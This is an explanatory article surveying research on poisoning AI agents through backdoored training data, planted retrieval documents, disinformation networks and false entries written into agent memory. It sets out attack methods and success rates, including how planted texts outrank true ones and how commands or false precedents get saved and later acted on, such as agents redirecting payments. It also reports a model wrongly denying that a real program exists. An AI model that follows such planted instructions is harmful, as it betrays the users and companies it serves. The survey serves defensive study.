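| Archaic bird names, writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of cheating on tasks, giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Images of digits with a white patch, reading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

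Clarke and colleagues suggest that because the task and the trigger always appear together in the poisoned examples, the model can learn to link the unwanted behaviour to either one. Training tends to link the behaviour to the task, because the task makes up most of the prompt and this link takes a smaller change to the model. The behaviour then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where the task is absent. If the training data also includes clean examples of the same task, the task no longer reliably predicts the behaviour, so the model links the behaviour to the trigger instead.

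They express this as a regression model. The share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger turns up in a conversation is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)),

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data. It rises to 25% with 500 closely matching clean examples, 63% with 5,000 and 76% with 100,000. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), it stays at 3%.

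The experiments broadly agree with the model. General instruction data had no effect on the number lists or the bird names, though some of it slightly strengthened the cheating backdoor. The model doesn't explain why one of the two language models learned German from poisoned examples alone once there were about 50,000 of them. Both language models were small, and the researchers only fine-tuned them, so nobody knows whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

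This finding fits with the 250-document result better than it first appears to. Souly and colleagues always mixed their poison with a lot of clean text, so their models saw the contrast between the two from the start. The clean training that weakened their German backdoor came after the poisoning, when the model saw no more examples of the trigger.

In practice, a company could miss this kind of poisoning if it tests purchased data separately. Suppose the invoice agent's developer buys a set of traces, trains a test model on them alone and finds nothing wrong. The developer then mixes them with its own honest invoices, which look the same but lack the odd delivery code. The agent could learn from this contrast that the code matters.

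### False facts without a trigger

Some poisoning needs no trigger because the attacker wants the model to always be wrong about one subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they matched clean models on standard medical benchmarks.

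Unlike a backdoor, these errors could be found by asking about the right subject, but a tester would have to think of that subject first. For example, if enough web pages described a 6% "energy surcharge" as normal in the steel trade, a model might learn to accept one, and few companies would test their invoice agent for that.

### Who might do this

Attackers can feasibly plant poisoned data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of one well-known public training dataset. The 0.27% figure is a theoretical maximum, but it is nearly three times the share that Hu and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also cite research showing that planted content can get through realistic pipelines for collecting web text.

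Criminals have the clearest motive to poison training data, but they are probably the least willing to wait for results. Someone who poisons web pages has to wait for a new model to be trained on them and doesn't know which companies will use it, while an instruction hidden in an invoice can work the same day. Publishing a backdoored model or a free set of traces makes more sense for criminals than poisoning web pages, because they control the proportion of poisoned data and can target specific users, such as people looking for a cheap accounting agent.

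A state can be patient, and it may care about only one target. The file-path trigger suits espionage well because it would activate only on the target's own machines, and the spies would not need to send the agent anything.

Activists have tried most openly to poison training data. Nightshade, a tool that University of Chicago researchers released in 2024, lets artists alter their pictures so that image generators trained on them learn false associations. In January 2026, The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a project whose organizers ask website owners to feed faulty data, including code with subtle errors, to the programs that collect text for AI companies.

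Campaigns like these are meant to make models fail for everyone, but the research supports that plan less than their organisers may think. The 250 documents made a model fail only when the trigger was present. Making it fail for everyone probably requires poisoning a much larger share of the training data, and a developer who notices the damage can remove the source and retrain the model. Faulty code may do more harm by misleading the occasional agent that finds it through search than by damaging models through training.

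### Evidence from deployed agents

There seems to be no public case of a deployed agent harming someone because an attacker poisoned its training data. All the success rates above come from researchers who poisoned their own models, most of them much smaller than the ones behind commercial agents. The activist campaigns are evidence of real attempts, but not of damage.

The lack of cases is somewhat reassuring, since criminals do exploit other weaknesses in AI agents, but victims may not recognise the attack. A backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves no evidence, and one that somebody has triggered may look like a random mistake. If the invoice agent paid the wrong account, the company would check the invoice, the contract, the ledger and the agent's notes, and find nothing wrong. It could test for the backdoor by running the same invoice again with and without the odd delivery code, but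 only if someone suspected the code and the vendor had not already replaced the model.

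## False documents planted for agents to find

An attacker who can't influence an agent's training can still plant a false document where the agent looks things up, but the document has to compete with everything else the agent might read.

### How retrieval works

In most document stores, software splits each document into passages, for example of 100 words, before anyone asks a question. A model called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, and passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the software ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to it. The software then inserts the top k passages into the language model's input, where k is a number the developer chose, such as five. The ranking measures relevance, and no step checks whether a passage is true.

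Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, gave the first clear account of what a planted text must do to succeed. It must rank among the top k passages for the target question, and the model must adopt its claim after reading it. The chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted, if retrieved).

A small example with five stored documents shows what each condition requires of the attacker. Suppose the invoice agent searches for "What is the agreed price of the steel bracket?" and reads the top two results. To keep the example simple, the search doesn't use vectors. It scores each document by the number of words it shares with the question, divided by √(words in the question × words in the document). The score ignores small words, which leaves four in the question: agreed, price, steel and bracket.

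| Document | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Contract: "Agreed price steel bracket $4.20 each" | 4 of 6 | 0.82 |
| Amendment: "Steel bracket price falls 5% above 400 units" | 3 of 8 | 0.53 |
| Delivery terms: "Supplier delivers steel bracket orders within ten days" | 2 of 8 | 0.35 |
| Tax note: "Supplier tax number changed January" | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Planted: "Supplier now charges $6.10 per unit" | 0 of 6 | 0 |

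The planted document might mislead a model that read it, but the agent never reads it. If the attacker replaces its text with the four words of the question, the document scores 1.00 and ranks first, but it no longer contains a price, so the agent answers $4.20 from the contract. If the attacker instead just adds those four words before the false claim, the document scores 0.63 and ranks second. It also pushes out the amendment, so the agent no longer sees the discount.

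The agent now sees two prices and has to choose between them. To hide the true price, the attacker has to fill both places with planted documents that each score above 0.82. More generally, when an agent retrieves k documents, k planted ones can hide the true one completely.

### Five planted texts per question

Zou and colleagues tested planted documents on three stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. They chose 100 target questions per store and, for each question, planted five short texts containing a false answer. They did this without seeing the store's contents or querying the model that would read the texts. With PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, the system gave the false answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions for the three stores, respectively.

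They also tried texts designed to meet only one condition. On the first store, whose questions came from real web searches, the results were:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false claim alone | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

The false claim did fairly well by itself because a false statement about the right subject often resembles the question. On the second store, it succeeded every time.

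These figures do show that five texts can defeat a store of millions, but that common summary is slightly misleading. The system read five passages and the attacker supplied five, so the model received almost nothing else. The size of the store hardly matters if planted texts fill all five places. The attack's success rate fell when the system read more than five passages, and also fell, to 72%, 58% and 52%, when the researchers used a simple agent that could search several times.

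*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question, fewer than in earlier attacks, and still reported better results.

Besides ranking passages, some newer stores extract people, companies and products from the documents and link them in a graph, so that the model can follow connections. According to *KEPo* (2026), ordinary planted texts work poorly in these stores because they form isolated clusters that rank low. But *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) found that the graph also lets an attacker write one text that affects the answers to several questions. For instance, a planted text that changes the recorded owner of the bracket supplier could affect every answer that depends on who owns it.

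Small text edits can do a lot of damage to a graph. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports one attack that steered chosen answers more than 93% of the time and another that cut accuracy from 95% to 50% by changing less than 0.05% of the text. *KEPo*'s own attack adds an invented history of how a fact changed. In the toy store, that might be a note that the price rose from $4.20 to $6.10 in March, which links the false price to the genuine one and explains why they differ.

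### Whether searching again helps

An agent that runs more searches can compare more sources, but it is also more likely to read a page that an attacker planted. Suppose one search in ten returns a planted page and the agent believes 60% of the planted claims it reads. With one search, it gives a false answer 6% of the time. With ten independent searches, its chance of reading at least one planted page is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Ten searches give fewer false answers than one only if comparing sources cuts the agent's chance of believing planted claims, once it has read any, from 60% to below about 9%.

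*Poisoning the Well*, a paper from the software company Salesforce, describes tests in which agents using two open-weight OpenAI models were given difficult questions that took several searches to answer. When researchers planted a false document in the search results, the agents gave the attacker's answer about 80% of the time. They also searched less and reported more confidence. Often they looked for support for the planted claim, found none and gave the false answer anyway.

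When the agents had to find the planted document among more than 100,000 genuine ones, the larger model gave the false answer to 22.9% of questions. If it accepted the planted document's answer as often as before, it found the document for only about 29% of questions, so the attacker's main difficulty was getting the document retrieved. The questions were also unusually hard. Even without an attack, the larger model answered only 21.9% correctly, so it rarely had the right answer to compare with the false one.

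An attacker can make agents more likely to retrieve false text by adding it to a page they already use. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, ran 176 questions through three open-source research agents, which make many searches and write a report. Different searches on the same topic kept returning the same pages that anyone can add to, such as Reddit threads. For each topic, the researchers picked the page an agent retrieved most often and simulated adding about 13 words praising something made up, such as a restaurant.

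| Agent | Pages retrieved per question | Runs in which the altered text reached the agent |
|---|---|---|
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 57.4% |
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 60.6% |
| STORM | 28.4 | 76.2% |

The agent that read most widely came across the planted text most often. Wide reading is the expected cause, but the three agents also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't prove it. The planted text reached Co-STORM in 60.6% of runs, and Co-STORM named the invented thing in 50.6% of those, or about 31% of all runs. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, and newer models may be harder to mislead.

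The choice of sources also matters. Only three of the 748 citations in reports by OpenAI's Deep Research went to pages of this kind, compared with 12.1% of citations for Google's equivalent. (The researchers couldn't attack these two without altering the real web.)

The best evidence that repeated searching protects agents comes from *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted pages about invented brands among 72,039 real pages and asked for shopping advice. Two models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, answered once after a single search and once with up to ten rounds of searching and reading. Both recommended invented brands less often when they could keep searching, even on questions where they saw planted pages with both methods.

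However, the models got little better at recognising bad evidence. They may just have found more real brands to recommend. Across all ten models in the study, agents that had seen a planted page later found independent evidence about the brand about 2% of the time. Telling them to be cautious raised this to 17%. Even then, they recommended the invented brand in 28.6% of cases when the planted pages just praised it, and in 38.6% when the pages added fake ratings, certificates and test reports. The agents checked equally often in both cases, so their checks seem not to have exposed the better forgeries.

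Research agents can adopt false conclusions from documents that their underlying models identify as misleading when that is their only task. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated misleading documents and kept the 5,933 that passed a manual check and that five models, each checking with web search, all judged misleading. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* then tested research agents running on three of those models, along with Google's. Adding one of the documents to an agent's sources raised the average share of reports that reached the false conclusion from zero to 54.7%. Agents adopted the false conclusion most often when the document arrived just before they wrote the report, when they had little time left to question it.

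This suggests that an agent's developer should make checking a separate task. If an agent runs more searches while writing a report, it may just find more claims to accept as true.

### Invented products on the open web

Companies already plant web pages for paying clients, a service often called generative engine optimisation. On March 15, 2026, a consumer-rights programme on Chinese state television exposed part of this trade. According to Bi and colleagues, the investigators invented a fitness tracker called the Apollo-9 and published fake expert reviews, rankings and customer stories about it online. Several chatbots then named it among their top choices.

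An attacker can more easily get planted pages retrieved if they describe an invented product. Before the broadcast, no honest website had a reason to write about the Apollo-9, so anyone who searched for it by name would have found only planted pages. In a general search for fitness trackers, those pages still had to outrank real reviews, but nobody had yet published a warning about the Apollo-9.

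Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, measured how models handle false pages in search results. They gave 12 models ten real search results for each of 225 products and replaced a real brand's name with an invented one in the top three. The models recommended the invented brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases. When they altered only the first result, the two weakest models recommended the invented brand 27% of the time, but the same page had almost no effect when it appeared lower in the list.

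Knowledge of real brands seems to make models less likely to recommend invented ones. On average, the models recommended an invented restaurant brand in 81.7% of cases but an invented phone or computer brand in only 22.8%.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, ran a similar test on 13 models that did their own searching, with questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Success rates ranged from zero to 31.4%. The two studies disagree strikingly about which models are safe:

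| Model | Fake recommended, Luo and Chen | Fake recommended, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 31.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant of the models Luo and Chen tested, but the least resistant of those Chen and colleagues tested. The two studies used different kinds of forgery, which probably explains part of the difference. Chen and colleagues mostly used newly written pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged them as possibly coordinated. Luo and Chen changed only a name in a genuine page, which leaves much less to notice. When they also tested wholly invented pages, Sonnet was the only one of their 12 models that recommended fewer fakes. A company that picks a model from one of these rankings could easily pick the wrong one for the attack it will face.

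Chen and colleagues also found that planting several different sources worked much better than planting one, while extra copies of a single page made no difference. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the fake product 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two apparently independent pages and 77% with three. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that further documents of any kind had little effect. Their first document already worked more than half the time, and a claim about an obscure research finding may face less competition than a product does.

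The studies also found different effects from reasoning. Turning it on made two small models recommend more fakes in Luo and Chen's tests, by 9 and 18 percentage points, but made two other models recommend fewer in Bi and colleagues' tests, by 9 to 20 points. This may be because Bi and colleagues' agents could search again to check a suspicious result, while Luo and Chen's models could only reason about the ten pages they were given.

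Suspicion can also lead to errors. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real program for running agents, without planting any pages. In eight of ten cases it wrongly denied that OpenClaw, or a way of adding to it, existed. GPT-5.4-mini, which had recommended only 0.8% of the fakes in the main test, answered these questions sensibly. But when the researchers planted three pages about an invented add-on, GPT-5.4-mini told the user to install it in all ten cases.

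Planted pages can also defeat a safety check. Suppose an invoice agent receives an email, apparently from a supplier, with new bank account details. The agent looks up the supplier's phone number so that a clerk can call to confirm the change. If the fraudster who sent the email has also planted a false number in a few business directories, the clerk may call the fraudster, who confirms the change.

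### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute over planted web pages concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimates that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them; one of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month. Researchers therefore suspect that the articles are aimed at AI models, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

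In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test a month later and found a rate of 5%. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, they attributed the few failures to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources have barely covered.

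Much of the gap between the two studies' results comes from their questions. NewsGuard's full report describes three questions for each of 15 false claims. One asked neutrally about the claim, one assumed it was true, and one tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated the false claim. The other study put 13 questions, five of them adapted from NewsGuard's, to four chatbots repeatedly from Britain and Switzerland, and only 21 of the 416 answers supported the false claim.

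NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for the three versions, but it gave some figures to the German broadcaster DW. *Fact check* (Walter and Muros, 2025) reports wrong answers to neutral or leading questions "in around 16% of all cases", but it's unclear which cases that covers. If it means the 300 neutral and leading questions, chatbots repeated the claim in about 69% of answers to the manipulative ones. If it means all 450 answers, the rates are 24% for neutral and leading questions and about 53% for manipulative ones. On either reading, the manipulative questions raised the headline figure a lot, but the neutral and leading ones still produced at least three times the rate in the later study.

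Leading questions may explain some of the remaining difference. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", about a ban that never happened, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists no Pravda citations in answers to that question. Later that year, in an informal retest published by UTS (2025), an Australian university, ChatGPT and Copilot both called the claim false.

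The studies also counted misinformation differently. NewsGuard included answers that repeated the claim with only a warning to be careful, while Alyukov and colleagues included only answers that confirmed it. Timing could matter too. Walter and Muros note that chatbots do worse on new falsehoods that fact-checkers have not yet written about, and Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on April 22, nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard had publicised several of the claims.

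The two studies' results are much closer on how often the network's pages reached the chatbots. In NewsGuard's test, 56 of 450 answers (12%) linked to the network's false stories, while in the other study, 34 of 416 (8%) cited the network's sites. The results therefore differ mainly on how often chatbots treated what they found as true. Of the 34 answers, only four used the links to support the false claim, though about a third presented them as one side of "conflicting reports".

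All 34 came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had mostly ignored, and none in response to the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues take this as evidence for data voids and against grooming. The two explanations are compatible, because repeating a story across fringe websites is a way to exploit a data void, as Lawfare, a site on law and national security, points out. The Apollo-9 investigators created a data void by inventing a product, then filled it themselves.

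The Pravda network may also be reaching more reliable sources. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, from DFRLab, a research group that studies online influence operations, found the network's sites cited in Wikipedia articles and in X's Community Notes. A chatbot that avoided every Pravda site could still pick up a claim from those articles or notes.

To settle how often chatbots repeat the claims, researchers would have to ask the same chatbots the same neutral and leading questions on the same day, score the answers by one rule and publish them all. They could test the cause separately by comparing how chatbots respond to equally obscure false claims, some that the network has published and others that nobody has. If chatbots affirmed both kinds equally often, they would just be agreeing with the question, and the network would be making little difference. If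 they affirmed only the published claims, the network's articles would be influencing their answers. Repeating the questions with web search turned off would show whether the claims had entered the models' training or only their search results.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that ordinary users will rarely see this material, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject. That is reassuring for people who ask chatbots about the news. Companies are more exposed if they use agents to check who owns a small bracket manufacturer, or whether it has moved its bank account, because such agents routinely run searches of this kind.

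## False entries in an agent's memory

A planted page can mislead an agent only when the agent finds it. But if the agent saves a claim from the page in its long-term memory, the claim can affect later sessions in which the agent never visits the page, even if the page is gone by then.

### How agents write and recall memory

An agent's memory software saves notes to a store and puts some of them back into the model's input in later sessions. Dash and colleagues distinguish three kinds of notes. Facts describe the user and the outside world, such as a supplier's bank account. Experiences record what the agent did and how it turned out. Procedures, often called skills, are steps the agent can load and follow. A false procedure is especially dangerous because the agent carries it out instead of just taking it into account.

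Memory systems differ in what they keep and how they retrieve it. A-MEM saves each session as a note and links it to related notes. Mem0 has a model extract individual facts and drops the rest. Graphiti keeps the full text and builds a graph of people, companies and their relations, and its search returns facts from the graph. Letta adds a small "core" of notes to every session and searches the rest when a task arrives.

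A false claim therefore has to get through three stages, which *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) measures separately. The software has to write it, a later task has to retrieve it, and the model has to act on it:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved).

An agent can also drop the harmful part of a claim when saving it to memory. If the invoice agent shortens a fraudster's email to "the bracket supplier has new bank details" and leaves out the account number, the note is useless to the fraudster.

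One successful write can be enough because the note is a separate copy that survives even if the company discovers the fraudulent email and deletes it from every inbox. Usually nothing in the note links it to the email, so whoever cleans up may not know the note exists.

### How much access the attacker needs

The first attacks on agents' memories assumed that the attacker had privileged access. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) studied agents that save past tasks and look up similar ones as examples. Their attacker could add entries directly to the memory and knew which encoder turned text into vectors. The attack also needed a trigger phrase in the user's request. Requests containing the phrase had similar vectors, far from those of ordinary requests, so the search returned the planted examples for those requests and rarely for others.

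The researchers tested agents for driving, answering questions and handling health records. With less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned, the search returned planted entries 82% of the time, and the whole attack worked 63% of the time. The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate above 80%, which is closer to the retrieval figure than to the 63%. Few outsiders can write to a company's memory store, but Chen and colleagues point out that some agents rely on stores that other companies host or on sources that anyone can edit.

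*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MINJA, an attack that does not require direct access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who only asks questions, but all users must share one memory. Suppose a hospital's agent looks up patients' records. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a remark that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent answers using B's data and saves the exchange as an example. The attacker repeats this, shortening the remark each time, until the memory contains normal-looking questions about A with answers that use B's data. When another user asks for A's prescription, the agent may follow these examples and return B's.

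On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the planted records produced the attacker's result 76.8% of the time. The attack may succeed less often in real systems. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that a January 2026 paper on health-record agents described MINJA's conditions as idealised. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, note that AgentPoison and MINJA assume the system stores text as it arrives, whereas many real systems extract and rewrite parts of it. But rewriting isn't a reliable defence. Their own attack worked up to 95% of the time, partly because its trigger resembled a name, and models tend to leave names unchanged.

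Shared memory is also becoming more common. Wang and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude Tag, an agent that serves everyone in a Slack channel and builds a memory of the channel. If the purchasing and accounting departments shared an agent like this, someone who took over one employee's account could influence the answers everyone else received.

### Four write channels and six attacks

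Dash and colleagues assume an attacker with much less access, who can only place text where the agent will read it, for example in an email. This attacker can't edit the memory or send messages as the user, and doesn't know which model the agent runs on. Dash and colleagues describe four channels through which agents write notes, and six attacks that exploit these channels.

The simplest way to plant a false entry is "explicit command insertion". For example, a web page might contain an instruction to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication, and the agent saves this as the user's preference. In "conditional command insertion", the agent saves the claim only after the user says something like "yes" or "OK". The agent asks an innocent question, the user agrees, and the agent treats the answer as permission to save the claim.

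Agents also save notes under a standing policy. In the agent's permanent instructions (the system prompt), a developer may tell it to save anything relevant or important, without defining either word. "Policy-conformant fact injection" exploits this with a false statement that seems worth saving. In one of the researchers' examples, a document for network administrators describes re-entering passwords on the attacker's website as standard procedure. "False precedent insertion" uses a made-up record of a successful task. An attacker might send the invoice agent a fake log of last quarter's payments that includes a successful one to the bracket supplier's "new" account.

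The third channel is compaction, in which the agent condenses a long session into a summary and saves it. The model that writes the summary tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. In "salience-driven compaction poisoning", the attacker therefore repeats a claim in several places, often in different words. The attacker can also choose the length of the planted text so that compaction starts while the claim is still in the model's input.

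Some agents turn a completed task into a reusable skill. In "skill-procedure insertion", an attacker gets a harmful step into the task, such as downloading settings from the attacker's website, and the agent copies that step into the skill. The problem is worse in agents that refine their skills with use, because they count any step that ran without an error as a good one, even if it sent money to a fraudster's account.

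### Results on OpenClaw and HERMES

To compare the attacks, Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 cases. Each case put one attack into material, such as an email or a file, that an agent had to read for an ordinary task. After the session, a second model checked whether the agent's memory contained the planted claim. The researchers then opened a new session, asked a related question and checked whether the claim had changed the agent's behaviour. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

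| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used, if saved | HERMES: saved | HERMES: used, if saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False precedent | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
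| Harmful step in a skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

On average, an attack has about a 5% chance of working from start to finish on OpenClaw and a 43% chance on HERMES. These averages come from multiplying the two rates for each attack.

Both agents used the same model, so the gap must come from the software around it. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, and it compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, which is less than a page of text. It also copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a false note enters the model's context whatever the task is. OpenClaw's notes enter the context only if the model calls a search tool.

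Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help agents with long projects also make them easier to poison. This is plausible, but two agents are too few to show how closely usefulness and risk are linked. OpenClaw seldom reads its notes, which helps protect it from false entries but presumably also makes it less useful, because it will miss true entries too.

On HERMES, a plausible false fact got into memory more often than an explicit command to remember something, but the agent acted on it less often. Overall, commands worked 37% of the time and false facts 27%. The agent may have saved commands less often because a command in the middle of a document looks out of place. Once saved, however, a preference for skipping a security check gives the agent a specific action to take, while a fact has an effect only if the agent applies it to the task.

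On OpenClaw, false facts did worse at both stages, and only about one in 200 worked from start to finish. An attacker might still prefer them, because tools that detect prompt injection catch fewer of them.

The question in the second session was always about the subject of the planted claim, which probably raised these rates, since a real user might not bring up that subject for months. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers labelled the material as external and told the agent not to trust it, which probably lowered the rates. Another model might also behave differently.

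Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an attack much closer to invoice fraud. In one scenario, an email falsely claims that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address and, when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, sends the message to the attacker. Across 16 scenarios, five memory systems and four models, the agents saved about 98% of the planted claims and acted on about 60%. The attacker could tailor the wording to the kind of request the researchers later made, and the agents' memories held only five days of simulated office work, so 60% is probably close to a worst case.

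Politely worded false facts worked less well when the attacker wanted the agent to break a rule, such as never sending an email without the user's review. Torres and colleagues think the agents treated these notes as optional guidelines. If the same pattern holds for payments, an attacker could more easily use a false note to change a supplier's bank account than to remove the requirement that a person approve large invoices.

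### When memory is already full

Most tests of memory poisoning start with an empty or nearly empty memory, but an agent that has worked for a year has many ordinary notes. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They built 155 sequences of sessions, of up to 60 tasks each, covering office work, travel, banking and Slack. In each run, they added an attacker's instruction to one tool result, usually in the first task. The instruction might be to send $10 to a certain account or to recommend a certain hotel. The agent then continued with ordinary tasks, and its memory system updated itself after each one.

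The researchers recorded separately whether the instruction was in memory after the first task, how often later tasks retrieved it and how often the agent did what the attacker wanted. They ran 31 sequences of mixed tasks with an empty memory and then again after loading about 48 earlier conversations. Each memory system had 124 runs under each condition, all with GPT-5.6-Luna. In this table, the first figure is for an empty memory and the second for one with history:

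| Memory system | Runs that stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks on which the attack worked | Runs with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letta | 97% / 96% | 55.7% / 7.9% | 14.3% / 0% | 37.9% / 0% |
| Memora | 98% / 97% | 74.4% / 44.2% | 8.4% / 5.3% | 60.5% / 45.2% |
| A-MEM | 97% / 98% | 70.0% / 38.0% | 8.2% / 4.7% | 46.8% / 31.5% |
| Mem0 | 49% / 48% | 38.0% / 19.4% | 6.4% / 2.6% | 32.3% / 21.8% |
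| Graphiti | 97% / 100% | 13.2% / 5.3% | 2.7% / 1.5% | 25.0% / 12.9% |

The history made almost no difference to how often the systems stored the planted note, but it made every system retrieve the note less often because there were more entries to choose from. Ranked by the share of later tasks affected, Letta went from the most vulnerable of the five systems to the least, while the other four stayed in the same order.

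Letta's core notes probably explain the change. When the memory is empty, a false instruction can easily get into the core notes, which Letta then includes in every session. Without the history, the attack still worked on about 15% of Letta's tasks more than 30 sessions later, while its effect on the other systems faded. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing notes influence what Letta adds to the core notes.

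Another of their tests, which used sequences of tasks about a single subject and attack texts that a second model had refined for each memory system, supports this explanation. When they planted the text halfway through instead of at the start, the share of later tasks affected fell from 46% to 7% with Letta but only from 44% to 32% with A-MEM, and it rose slightly with Mem0.

A company that compared these systems right after installation would therefore have ranked Letta as the riskiest, although it was the safest once it had some history. The result also suggests that an agent needs the most protection when it is new. Letta may not be immune even though no attack succeeded in 124 runs, because a true success rate of about 2% could also produce that result.

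### Why stored poison often does nothing

With a history loaded, A-MEM stored the instruction in 98% of runs, but the attack worked on fewer than 5% of later tasks.

One reason is that a memory system may store text that its search never returns. In a banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the attacker's instruction word for word, but its search of the graph returned facts that didn't include it.

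Retrieved notes can also be irrelevant to the task, as when an instruction to transfer money comes up during a request to compare rental cars. In the mixed sequences without history, when A-MEM's agent retrieved the attacker's instruction, it acted on it in 27% of tasks from the same field as the attack but in only 5% of other tasks.

An agent doesn't always follow a planted note, even when the note is relevant to its task. In the single-subject tests, Letta running GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the planted text on every later task, but the attack worked on only 15% of them. The retrieval figure includes cases where only a fragment of the instruction came back, which may have been too little to act on.

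Even an attack that rarely works on a single task becomes more likely to succeed at least once as an agent does more tasks. With a history loaded, the attack worked on 5.3% of Memora's later tasks, but 45% of its runs included at least one success. If an agent pays invoices, one success may be enough to cause harm.

An agent that acts on a false note may also save a record of what it did, and later tasks can retrieve that record. Among tasks that retrieved poisoned entries in the single-subject tests, 18% to 40%, depending on the memory system, retrieved at least one entry that the system had written or altered after the original attack. With the refined attack texts, the range was 37% to 63%.

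This makes cleaning up harder. Suppose the invoice agent pays the bracket supplier's money into a fraudster's account and saves a note that it paid the supplier there. The note accurately records the payment. If the company later deletes only the original false note, the payment record remains and looks like a precedent for using the same account. To be safe, someone has to check everything the agent has written since the attack.

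### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

Ordinary businesses already try to plant notes in AI assistants' memories. In February 2026, Microsoft reported a practice it calls "AI recommendation poisoning". Its security researchers had spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and had found prompts from 31 companies that tried to influence what the assistants remembered. (The report's summary counts over 50 prompts, while the body counts 50.)

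The method works because many assistants can be opened from a link with a request already filled in. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button's link contains instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source, or as the place to go for a certain subject. The user gets the summary and may never notice the second instruction.

The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft found no criminals among them. The most aggressive prompts tried to save whole passages of advertising, including lists of product features. Another prompt promoted a site whose address was easy to confuse with that of a well-known site. The researchers traced the trend to free tools, including a software package called CiteMET. Promoters advertise these tools as a way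 to "build presence in AI memory". Adding such a button to a website can be as easy as installing a plugin.

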